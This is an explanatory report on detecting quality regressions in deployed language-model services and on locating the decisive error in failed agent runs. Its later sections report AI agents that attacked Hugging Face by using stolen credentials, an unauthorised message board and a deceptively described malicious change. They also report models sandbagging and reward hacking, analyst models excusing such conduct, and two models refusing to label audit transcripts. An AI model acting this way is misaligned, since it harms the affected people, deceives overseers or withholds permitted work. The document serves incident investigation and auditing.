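Trials from the same user or the same question are not independent, so a slice provides less information than its number of trials suggests. Sticky routing produces this kind of clustering. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data. Suppose the 36 requests come from four users with nine requests each, and the results within a user have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides 36 by 1 + (9 − 1) × 0.5, giving the equivalent of about seven independent trials.

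Many teams apparently underestimate the noise in their evaluations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A drop that looks like two standard errors would then be only 0.8 to 1.2, which is within ordinary variation. The same paper compares two samples from the same unchanged model, a check that any team can copy. If the test often finds a difference between them, its error estimate is wrong.

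### The price of many slices

Suppose a company serves five models on four kinds of hardware, with ten server pools for each combination, making 200 slices. If it tests each slice daily with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will get about ten alarms on a day when nothing is wrong.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each slice then triggers an alarm only if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed, is below 0.025% instead of 5%. The chance of one or more false alarms across all 200 slices is at most 5%, however much the slices overlap.

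For a severe fault, this requires few extra trials. In the sample-size formula, z_α rises from 1.96 to 3.66, so the affected pool needs about 93 trials per group instead of 36. Covering all 200 slices takes about 18,600 trials, far fewer than 440,000. Slicing is usually limited by how little traffic each slice contains. Even a million slices would need only about 180 trials each, but few companies would have enough scored conversations to fill them.

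Bonferroni is stricter than necessary if the team can tolerate an occasional false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of alarms that are false, here to 5%, provided the tests are independent or tend to rise and fall together. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/200, the next with 2 × 5%/200, and so on. It then finds the last p-value that falls below its limit and flags that slice and every slice before it. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.004, and the rest are much larger. The first five limits are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125, so the procedure flags four slices, while Bonferroni would flag two.

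*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) applies this procedure to behaviours instead of servers. A language model compares paired answers from two versions of a model and describes possible differences in plain words. The method then tests each proposed difference on answers that were not used to generate it. An engineer who finds a suspicious slice by browsing a dashboard should also test it on new data, because the data in which the slice was found will nearly always seem to confirm it.

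Uncorrected comparisons are common in published evaluations too. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing models, reanalyses a public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant after correction.

### Checking all the time

Monitoring also produces chance alarms because it tests the same slice repeatedly. If a team tests the accumulated data after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the false-alarm rate is about 19%.

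The running number in Li's judge monitor avoids this problem. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains such a number as the wealth built up in a test by betting against the assumption that nothing has changed. If that assumption is true, Li's limit on the chance of the number ever reaching 20 is 1 in 20. This limit follows from Ville's inequality, which applies if the bets are fair under the assumption and can never take the wealth below zero.

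For the server pool above, the usual failure rate is 20% and the team fears a rise to 50%. The team multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, after each failure and by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, after each pass. While the pool is healthy, the average factor is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. If half of the requests fail, a failure and a pass together multiply the wealth by about 1.56, which is 25% growth per request. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 14 requests. To cover 200 slices, the team can wait for 4,000 instead of 20, which takes about 37 requests.

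This bet is tuned to a severe fault, so it tends to lose money if the failure rate rises only to 30%. The team can split its starting wealth among several bets, each tuned to a fault of a different size, and add up their wealth. The bet also loses money while the pool is healthy, so if a fault begins after a month of normal service, the bet has a month of losses to recover.

A common fix is to reset the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The 1-in-20 guarantee then no longer holds, because the test can restart any number of times. Instead, the threshold sets a minimum for the average number of requests between false alarms, so a threshold of 100,000 gives an average of at least 100,000 requests. In the example, the test would still detect the fault after about 52 requests. The time of the last reset also gives a rough estimate of when the fault began, which engineers can compare with the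 dates of recent releases. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that methods like this, which find when a rate changed, should become central tools for monitoring deployed models.

### The same prompts before and after

A team can also reduce the noise by running the same prompts on the old and new versions and comparing the results prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both versions and some are easy for both, and pairing removes that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing in general because it requires only a better analysis.

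*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on McNemar's test (1947). The test counts only the prompts on which two versions of a model get different results. Of these, b are prompts that the old version passed and the new one failed, and c are prompts that the old version failed and the new one passed. If the new version is just as good, a change in either direction is equally likely, so b should be about half of b + c.

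In one experiment, the team at Amazon made a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some of its intermediate results at lower numerical precision. Accuracy fell by 0.79 percentage points on 25,282 questions. Roughly 1,240 answers changed from right to wrong, and 1,040 changed from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven towards wrong answers would be about 1 in 60,000. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have put the drop at only 1.8 standard errors, which many teams would dismiss.

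Flipped scores alone do not prove that the model has changed. Rerunning the unchanged model flipped 1.3% of the scores, and moving it to other hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. Rounding errors differ slightly between runs, which is sometimes enough to change an answer.

Kübler and colleagues report that their tests can detect drops as small as 0.3 points. Their evidence is a 0.29-point drop in a larger model, for which three versions of the test gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. This is a fairly weak detection, since their rule flags a model if any one of the three falls below 0.05. Even so, pairing reduces the number of trials needed. If 10% of prompts change outcome between versions, finding a drop from 80% to 77% takes about 870 prompts, each run on both versions, instead of 2,900 separate trials per group.

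A team can also run fewer prompts by dropping those the original model always passes or always fails. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times, with some added randomness, on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 such questions. Removing them shortened the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that occurred in two degraded versions of the model.

The problem of slices arises again here because the questions came from six benchmarks. Pooling all the flips works best when a fault affects every benchmark, while testing the benchmark with the largest drop works best when it affects only one. One compressed model showed no significant drop on the pooled test (p = 0.21) but did on the largest-drop test (p = 0.014, adjusted for the number of benchmarks), so a monitor that used only pooling would have missed it.

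### Canary releases and tests on live servers

In a canary release, a company first gives a new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users. If results are worse for that group than for the other users, the company stops the release and restores the old version. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix combines this with sequential tests, which let software monitor the results continuously and stop a bad release automatically. The two groups are compared over the same hours so that a sudden change in what users ask for affects both.

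A canary release slices traffic by software version. It works well when the new version damages many of the requests it handles. Anthropic used canary groups in 2025 and still missed its bugs, and the nature of those bugs suggests why. A bug that appears in 0.8% of requests is as rare in the canary group as anywhere else. The compiler bug appeared only with particular batch sizes, which a small group might seldom produce. The August 29 change affected how requests were distributed among existing servers, so testing a new version of the model's software would not have revealed the problem. After its April 2026 problems with Claude Code, Anthropic added gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before it is rolled out more widely.

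Continuous evaluation on production servers can catch some of the problems that a canary release misses. The team sends test prompts with known answers along the same path as users' requests and records which server answered each one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 36 of every 4,500 test prompts would reach a wrong server. That is enough to detect a 30-point drop if the team separates the results by server. However, the test prompts must resemble real traffic in length and timing, or the routing software may treat them differently.

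### Detecting changes in a model that someone else serves

Companies that build products on another company's model usually can't see which server answered or when the provider changed something, but they can compare today's outputs with last month's. A drift measure quantifies how much the outputs have changed. Simple ones include the average length of answers, the share of refusals and the number of tool calls per session. Such measures can reveal changes that don't show up in accuracy. Bajaj cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

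Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a more general monitor. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. For each prompt, it then computes the energy distance between the old answers and the new ones:

energy distance = 2 × (average distance between old and new) − (average distance among old) − (average distance among new)

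If nothing has changed, old and new answers differ from each other as much as answers within each group do, and the measured distance is close to zero. To test whether a larger distance could be chance, the monitor pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a distance at least as large. The share of splits that do is the p-value, and the monitor combines p-values over time with a sequential test.

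In controlled trials, the monitor detected a switch to a new model family, a new version, different serving software or compressed weights at the next check. A small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 checks to detect. In November 2025, the monitor compared companies serving the same open model, Kimi K2. Outputs from Moonshot, the model's creator, stayed stable, while those from DeepInfra changed at nearly every check. A month later, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

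This is expensive to do for hundreds of models, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for a cheaper signal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, they send the single letter "x" and ask for one token along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These log probabilities fluctuate a little, but their averages move if the model changes, even after a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly running 100 algebra questions. The researchers followed 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) for over four months and found 36 likely changes at six providers. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to these services, return log probabilities.

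*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are e^(d/T), where d is the difference between their raw scores. Suppose a tiny change to the model turns a tie into a difference of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the odds become 1.01 to 1, which is too small a shift to notice easily. At a temperature of 0.001, they become about 22,000 to 1, so a prompt that used to produce either token now almost always produces the same one. Without a near-tie, the prompt would produce the same token before and after such a small change.

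The method needs only five such prompts with three answers each. When two answers are equally likely, three draws are identical a quarter of the time, so a single check on one prompt is unreliable. When the researchers watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days, they averaged over the prompts, counted only shifts that persisted for at least four days, and found eight. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its changelog that it had replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a quite different one of 14 billion.

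These methods are good at detecting a change that affects everything an endpoint produces. They would be much worse at detecting a fault like Anthropic's, at least in its early weeks, since only about six of 800 requests would have reached a wrong server. They also don't show whether a change made the model worse, so a drift alarm is best used as a reason to run a paired evaluation.

### Complaints as a signal

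Complaints can reveal a fault that random sampling misses, because people who get bad answers complain more often. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary conversations leads to a complaint, compared with one in 200 faulty ones. A service with a million conversations a day normally receives about 100 complaints. If 0.8% of its conversations become faulty, it receives about 139, an increase of four standard deviations if complaints arrive independently. The same fault would be hard to notice in a random sample of several thousand conversations.

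Complaints are rarely independent of each other, though. A popular post can produce hundreds in an afternoon, and a new release makes people look for faults. Anthropic found the user reports in early August 2025 hard to distinguish from normal variation. Comparing complaint rates between slices of traffic, such as server pools, also helps, because a popular post should raise the rate in every pool, while a fault in one pool raises it mainly in that pool.

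In October 2025, OpenAI investigated users' complaints that its coding agent Codex had got worse. Neither the team's own use nor the main product metrics showed a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. The team was soon sorting more than 100 reports a day. It moved all employees to the setup that customers used. It also trained statistical models to predict whether users would come back from the hardware, software version, time of day and other features of their requests.

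With that many features, some will correlate with user retention by chance, so the team also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, and OpenAI removed those machines. Reports of answers that switched language mid-sentence led the team to a bug in how Codex restricted the choice of tokens. The bug had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so it would almost certainly not have shown up in an overall quality score.

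The team attributed the complaints partly to a change in how people used Codex, and found no single large fault. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. More sessions were using compaction over time, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell each time a conversation was compacted.

The overall failure rate can rise even if no type of session gets worse. If 5% of ordinary sessions and 15% of compacted ones fail, and the share of compacted sessions grows from 10% to 30%, the overall failure rate rises from 6% to 8%. An engineer who sees only the total may look for a bad release that doesn't exist. Separating the data by session type shows that both failure rates stayed constant while the share of compacted sessions grew, so the useful fix is to compaction itself. OpenAI improved how Codex handles repeated summaries and began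 to warn users that long conversations can make it less accurate.

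## Finding the step where an agent's run went wrong

Once engineers know which sessions are failing more often, they still have to open some of them to find out what happened. An agent's run can contain thousands of steps, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of a bad early decision may become visible only many steps later.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged, so the wrong price reached the final itinerary. Someone who read only the end of the trace would have found a budget that had apparently passed several checks.

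### The decisive step

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In this invented trace, a customer of the online shop has bought two lamps and wants to return one:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks to return one of the two lamps |
| 2 | Order tool returns "2 desk lamps, total €168" |
| 3 | Assistant writes in its notes: "Price of lamp: €168" |
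| 4 | Policy tool confirms that the customer can still return the lamp |
| 5 | Assistant requests a refund of €168 |
| 6 | Member of staff approves the request |
| 7 | Refund tool returns "completed" |
| 8 | Assistant tells the customer: "We have paid your refund of €168 for the lamp" |

An evaluator flags step 8, because a refund for one lamp should not equal the price of both. But correcting step 8 would change only the message, since the shop has already paid €84 too much. The customer would have received the right amount if the assistant had either requested €84 at step 5 or written the right price at step 3. Step 3 comes first, so it is the decisive step. Step 2 is earlier but contains no mistake.

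A more careful member of staff could also have stopped the payment at step 6, so a safeguard would have helped there as well as at the decisive step. The best place for one is probably just before step 5, where a few lines of code could compare each refund with the item's price. That check would also catch wrong amounts that weren't caused by a misread total.

The wrong note might survive for five steps partly because the assistant wrote it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues that placed the same false claims either in a model's own reasoning or in other sources. Models openly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared in their own reasoning.

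Calling step 3 decisive is a claim about events that never took place. The trace records what followed the wrong note, and nobody has a record of what would have followed a correct one. In symbols, the run is a sequence of steps x₁, x₂, …, x_N that ends in failure. To test step t, keep everything before it, replace x_t with a correct action x′_t, and let the run continue. If Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the decisive step is the smallest t for which

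Y(x₁, …, x_{t−1}, x′_t, whatever follows) = 1

This definition depends heavily on what happens after the corrected step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses a definition of this kind and assumes that the rest of the run unfolds correctly, but a real assistant might write down the right price and then make some other mistake. Zhang and colleagues define the step as the earliest one to introduce an error that matters to the failure and is not repaired before the end, which people can judge by reading alone. The two definitions will often give the same answer, but they can differ when a run contains two separate mistakes, either of which would have ruined it. The first mistake is then the earliest unrepaired error, although correcting it alone might not have saved the run.

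Sometimes none of the agent's steps caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) collected 100 failed runs and set aside 12 for this reason. A judge that must name a step will blame the agent in such cases, so its instructions need to allow "none of these" as an answer.

### How a judge searches a trace

Having a judge read the trace is the way to look for the decisive step that takes the least compute. If the judge reads the whole trace at once, it can compare distant steps, such as the order record at step 2 with the message at step 8. But when the run is long, the lines that matter are a tiny part of what it has to read.

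A judge can instead go through the trace one step at a time and stop at the first step that looks wrong. If the mistake comes after 100 harmless steps and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, it has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of reaching the mistake.

In repeated halving, the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half again, and continues until one step is left. A trace of 150 steps takes about eight rounds. But if each decision is right 90% of the time, all eight are right only about 43% of the time, and after one wrong decision the judge is searching steps that don't contain the mistake.

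Researchers began to measure these methods in 2025. TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for locating problems in agents' traces. Another benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. People labelled the responsible agent and the first decisive error in each run. Who&When is small, and *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that its decisive errors tend to come early in the run.

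LongRCA Bench is a harder test than Who&When. Its 1,140 failures come from software, travel-planning, web and customer-service tasks, with no errors planted by researchers. The runs average 156 steps, against 22 in Who&When. At least 48 steps follow the decisive step in half of the runs, and more than 100 follow it in 28.4%. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on both benchmarks, the five existing methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs but only 2.8% to 13.2% of the LongRCA runs. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so run length may not explain the whole gap.

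| Method | Right agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Right step, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Right step, GPT-5.6 Sol (200 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 26.2% | 7.6% | 17.0% |
| Step by step | 22.2% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| Repeated halving | 23.0% | 3.4% | 15.5% |
| ECHO | 27.5% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% | 30.0% |

(The 200 runs are a fixed subset with equal numbers from five sources, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others.)

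ECHO organises the trace at several levels of detail and takes a vote among several analyses. RCTA, which Zhang and colleagues propose, summarises the run in segments, uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. It also retrieves instructions that one agent gave another. If a planning agent had wrongly told a payment agent to refund €168, for example, the judge could see that the payment agent had only followed the planner's instruction.

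The highest score for finding the exact step on the subset was 31.5%, from RCTA with Kimi K3. The choice of method made a large difference. On the same 200 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA found 27.0% of the decisive steps, while GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% when it read the whole trace at once. None of the five models compared belongs to the GPT-6 generation, and newer models may well do better.

### Naming the agent is easier than naming the step

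RCTA identified the responsible agent about twice as often as the exact step. The gap was wider for 2025 models. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without access to the task's correct answer, identified the right agent in 51.7% of the Who&When runs from hand-built systems and the right step in 6.9%.

Naming the agent at fault is easier partly because there are few candidates. Always guessing the role most often at fault in each of LongRCA's five sources would be right 40.3% of the time, so RCTA's 51.1% is a modest improvement. A judge can also name the right agent by accident if it picks a harmless step that the same agent took.

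The agent's name may be enough to decide which team should investigate. It doesn't help in the refund case, where a single assistant took every step except the tools' replies and the approval. An engineer changing a prompt, a tool or a check needs to know that the assistant misread a total at step 3.

Some of the low scores are due to the difficulty of the question. When two people independently annotated the same LongRCA run, they named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step only 40.3% of the time. Their answers were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of the 1,200 runs it reviewed, partly because of unresolvable ambiguity. Even a careful human annotation should therefore be treated as one opinion about where a run went wrong.

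A judge can be more useful if it reports a range of steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* does this with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In a simple version, the judge gives every step a suspicion score. The team then looks at past failures whose decisive steps are known and picks a cutoff that about 90% of those steps reach. For a new failure, the team reports every step that reaches the cutoff. This list will contain the decisive step about 90% of the time if the new failures resemble the old ones. A weak judge produces a long list, but the engineer can at least see how little the judge has narrowed the search.

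### Planted failures make the task look easier

Researchers can avoid the disagreement among annotators by introducing the errors themselves, because they then know which step is decisive. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inject an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails.

In 311 of these runs, an agent played a text game, and GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the step where the run went wrong 56% to 59% of the time. That is far better than any result on LongRCA, but Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that simply choosing the last step with any written reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. When the builders resumed a run after injecting an error, this agent's later steps contained no reasoning, so the point where the reasoning stopped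 revealed where the error was.

Xu and Gao also trained judges on the benchmark's labels. These judges scored 99.7% or more, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the empty fields after the error were filled with plausible reasoning. The ordinary judges lost at most nine points, so they had not been relying on the empty fields. A company that trained its own investigator on such data could see it score almost perfectly in testing but identify the wrong step in real incidents.

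Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with ones that agents made on their own. Xu and Gao tried a simple classifier that read the words of one step at a time, so it could not check one step against another:

| Failures | One-step classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Agents' own errors (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical, but GPT-4.1 is much better on the failures that matter to a company. (Task type may explain part of the difference, since all the coding failures were planted and most of the other agent failures were not.) An investigator's score on planted failures is therefore weak evidence that it will find real ones. A company can learn more from its own past incidents, even if it has only a few dozen with reliable answers.

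### Rerunning from the suspected step

A judge that reads a finished trace can find a mistake and a failure in the same run, but it can't establish that the mistake caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrate this using MAST, a 2025 taxonomy of 14 ways groups of agents fail, derived from 150 traces. Its creators reported that failures to verify work "appear frequently even in successful runs". A failed run that contains poor verification may therefore have failed for some other reason.

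A rerun tests the claim directly. In the refund case, an engineer would restore the run to the point after step 2, replace the assistant's note with "Price of one lamp: €84", and let the assistant continue with a test copy of the payment system. If the assistant then issues the right refund, step 3 was probably decisive.

One such rerun isn't enough, because the assistant behaves partly at random and may misread the order only some of the time. Suppose 18 of 20 reruns with the corrected note end in the right refund. The engineer also needs 20 reruns from the same point without the correction. If six of those succeed, the success rate is 90% with the correction and 30% without it, which is strong evidence that the correction helps. With only one corrected rerun, the engineer would have a 30% chance of seeing a success even if the correction did nothing.

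The research tool DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved step and resumes the run. Another, REFLECT, inserts a message that repairs the suspected error, and also tries a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. The placebo matters because any interruption, whatever the message says, might prompt an agent to check its work and then succeed.

The engineer has to restore the surrounding world as well as the text that the agent sees. If the engineer changed the note after step 7, the assistant would see a correct history, but the shop would already have paid €168. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore recommend going back to a point before the mistake, or repairing the history and the world together, to measure the mistake's total effect.

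Restoring a run exactly is hard because a saved state can omit something that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

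Comparing the copies wouldn't have revealed the fault, and neither would comparing final results, which were the same in every case. A team should therefore first replay the run unchanged and compare it step by step with the original. The experiment used a fixed program in place of a model, so it doesn't show how often such differences would change a model's behaviour. If another company hosts the model, exact replay may be impossible, and the team then has to compare success rates over many runs.

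Reruns also use a lot of compute. At 40 reruns per step, testing every step of a 150-step run would take 6,000 reruns, while testing three suspected steps would take 120. It makes sense to have a judge or a person shortlist steps first and to rerun only from those.

### METR's investigation of more than a thousand runs

In the summer of 2026, METR faced this problem on a much larger scale when it investigated the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of these entries were fragments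 of files. After accounting for the fragments, the team had around 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages.

Nobody could read all this in the time available, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, the model searched every transcript, listed relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI analysts then studied the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest. People read some of the passages these analysts picked out.

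The message board made the decisive step harder to find, because the event that changed one agent's course could be in another agent's transcript. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. The investigators had to trace messages to the agents that wrote and read them before they could reconstruct how an agent had joined the attack.

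The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from an early figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A broad search for deception missed a whole kind of misconduct, which a narrower search later found in at least 96 cases. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

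METR was also worried that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description, but the GPT-5.6 Sol analyst did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves GPT-5.6 Sol, so an analyst was sometimes reviewing another instance of the same model. METR found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

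The checks that worked best compared the analysis with evidence from outside it. To find out whether they had the relevant transcripts, the investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. In their early set of about 285 transcripts, they could find the writer of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In the larger set, an analyst found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and identified the agent behind six more.

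The team also had to work out when each action happened, because a cause has to come before its effect. It estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test this, the team hid known times and checked how well the method recovered them. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, in a stretch with few known times. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which confirmed that the estimates were usually good.

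These checks support METR's account of what happened more strongly than its account of why. The investigators worked from records and conversations with staff and did not rerun the attack with one decision changed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run all the models involved in an incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, which would let them test a suspected cause.

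### How reliably AI can audit AI

METR's doubts about its analysts led Andy Hall and Dan Thompson to test how well models detect misbehaviour in transcripts. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), they reran METR's earlier tests on its MALT transcripts with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. A company would want to know about such refusals before an incident.

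These are good results for an investigation that starts from a known incident. About 700 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in METR's case came from agents that took part in the attack. An auditor that recognised 95% of the participants and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 665 correct flags and 30 false alarms. In the earlier example, with 10 million sessions and 100 serious failures a day, the same auditor would produce about 500,000 false alarms a day.

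Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case of misbehaviour, but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The earlier estimates of rare failures showed that auditors are useful for this only when the misbehaviour is fairly common.

The sandbagging cases are also somewhat artificial, because METR typically produced them by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing those instructions from the model's written reasoning. The auditors only had to decide whether a transcript contained misbehaviour, and the LongRCA results suggest they would do much worse if they had to name the step where it began.

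### The evidence that a diagnosis needs

An AI investigator can write a fluent and specific account of a failure whether or not the account is true. Before anyone acts on it, it should come with evidence that a person can check without trusting the investigator. For the refund case, that could look like this:

| Evidence | In the refund case | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations from the original trace, with step numbers | Step 2: "2 desk lamps, total €168". Step 3: "Price of lamp: €168" | The investigator misread or invented something |
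| The path from the mistake to the alert | The refund request, the payment and the message all use the figure from step 3 | The mistake was real but had no effect |
| Other explanations, including faults outside the agent | The order tool returned correct data | The agent gets the blame for a broken tool |
| Reruns with and without the correction | 18 of 20 right with it, 6 of 20 without | The mistake and the failure occurred together by chance |
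| A replay with nothing changed | Given the assistant's recorded actions, the tools returned the same results as before | The reruns started from the wrong state |
| Records that are missing | Nobody recorded what the member of staff saw at step 6 | The real cause lies outside the trace |
| The investigator's record on real failures | Right step in 12 of the last 40 cases | Readers trust a confident tone |

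The person who checks the quotations should open the original trace, since a second AI reviewer that reads only the first one's summary will miss whatever the summary left out. It also helps to give a different model the trace without the first diagnosis and see whether it picks the same step. Agreement supports the diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence than a rerun because both models may pick the same wrong step.

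Few diagnoses will have all this evidence, and a team doesn't always need it. The quotations and the path to the alert are enough to justify a temporary limit on refunds, because the limit does little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. If the team wants to retrain the model because it "misreads totals", it should do the reruns first.

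## Finding the component that caused the failure

In the refund case, the assistant went wrong at step 3, when it wrote down the price of two lamps as the price of one. An engineer still has to find which component caused the mistake. It could be the model's weights, the servers, a line in the system prompt or the wording of the order tool's replies, and each of these probably belongs to a different team. The engineer changes one component at a time and checks whether the mistake goes away.

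Investigators might run each test 20 times, starting from the saved state after step 2, and count how often the assistant writes down the wrong price. The results below are invented.

| Test | Wrong prices in 20 runs | What the result rules out | Records the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the input with nothing changed | 14 | A one-off accident | Exact text sent to the model, tool results, sampling settings |
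| Run it on last month's complete system | 2 | A weakness the assistant always had | Version of every component, by date |
| Put last month's model into today's system | 13 | The new model as the cause | Exact model version |
| Put last month's server software under today's system | 15 | The new server software as the cause | Software version, chip type, numerical precision |
| Put last month's system prompt into today's system | 1 | Changes outside the prompt as a cause on their own | Full text of every prompt |
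| Halve the list of eight prompt edits, three times | At least 12 with the sixth edit, at most 3 without it | The other seven edits | The edits in order |
| Delete only the line from the sixth edit, "Keep notes to five words" | 2 | Any other line as a cause on its own | None beyond those above |

The first test comes before the others because its result determines how many runs they need. If the assistant had made the mistake in only one of 20 runs, each later comparison would have needed hundreds.

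### Repeating the input

If none of the 20 repeats had gone wrong, the original failure might have been a rare accident. But by the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 15%, and the repeats might have left out a condition that the failure depends on.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort these conditions by layer in *The Token Not Taken*. Two runs of an agent can differ because of random token choices, the servers, the context that the harness builds, the code that interprets the model's output, or the tools. Fixing the random seed controls only the token choices. To control the rest, a team has to save the context exactly as the model received it, including retrieved documents, memory and the list of tools, and play back recorded tool results. But if the order tool itself returned something wrong, every replay will contain the same error, and swapping other components won't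 fix it. A team should therefore also call the live tool once and compare its result with the recorded one.

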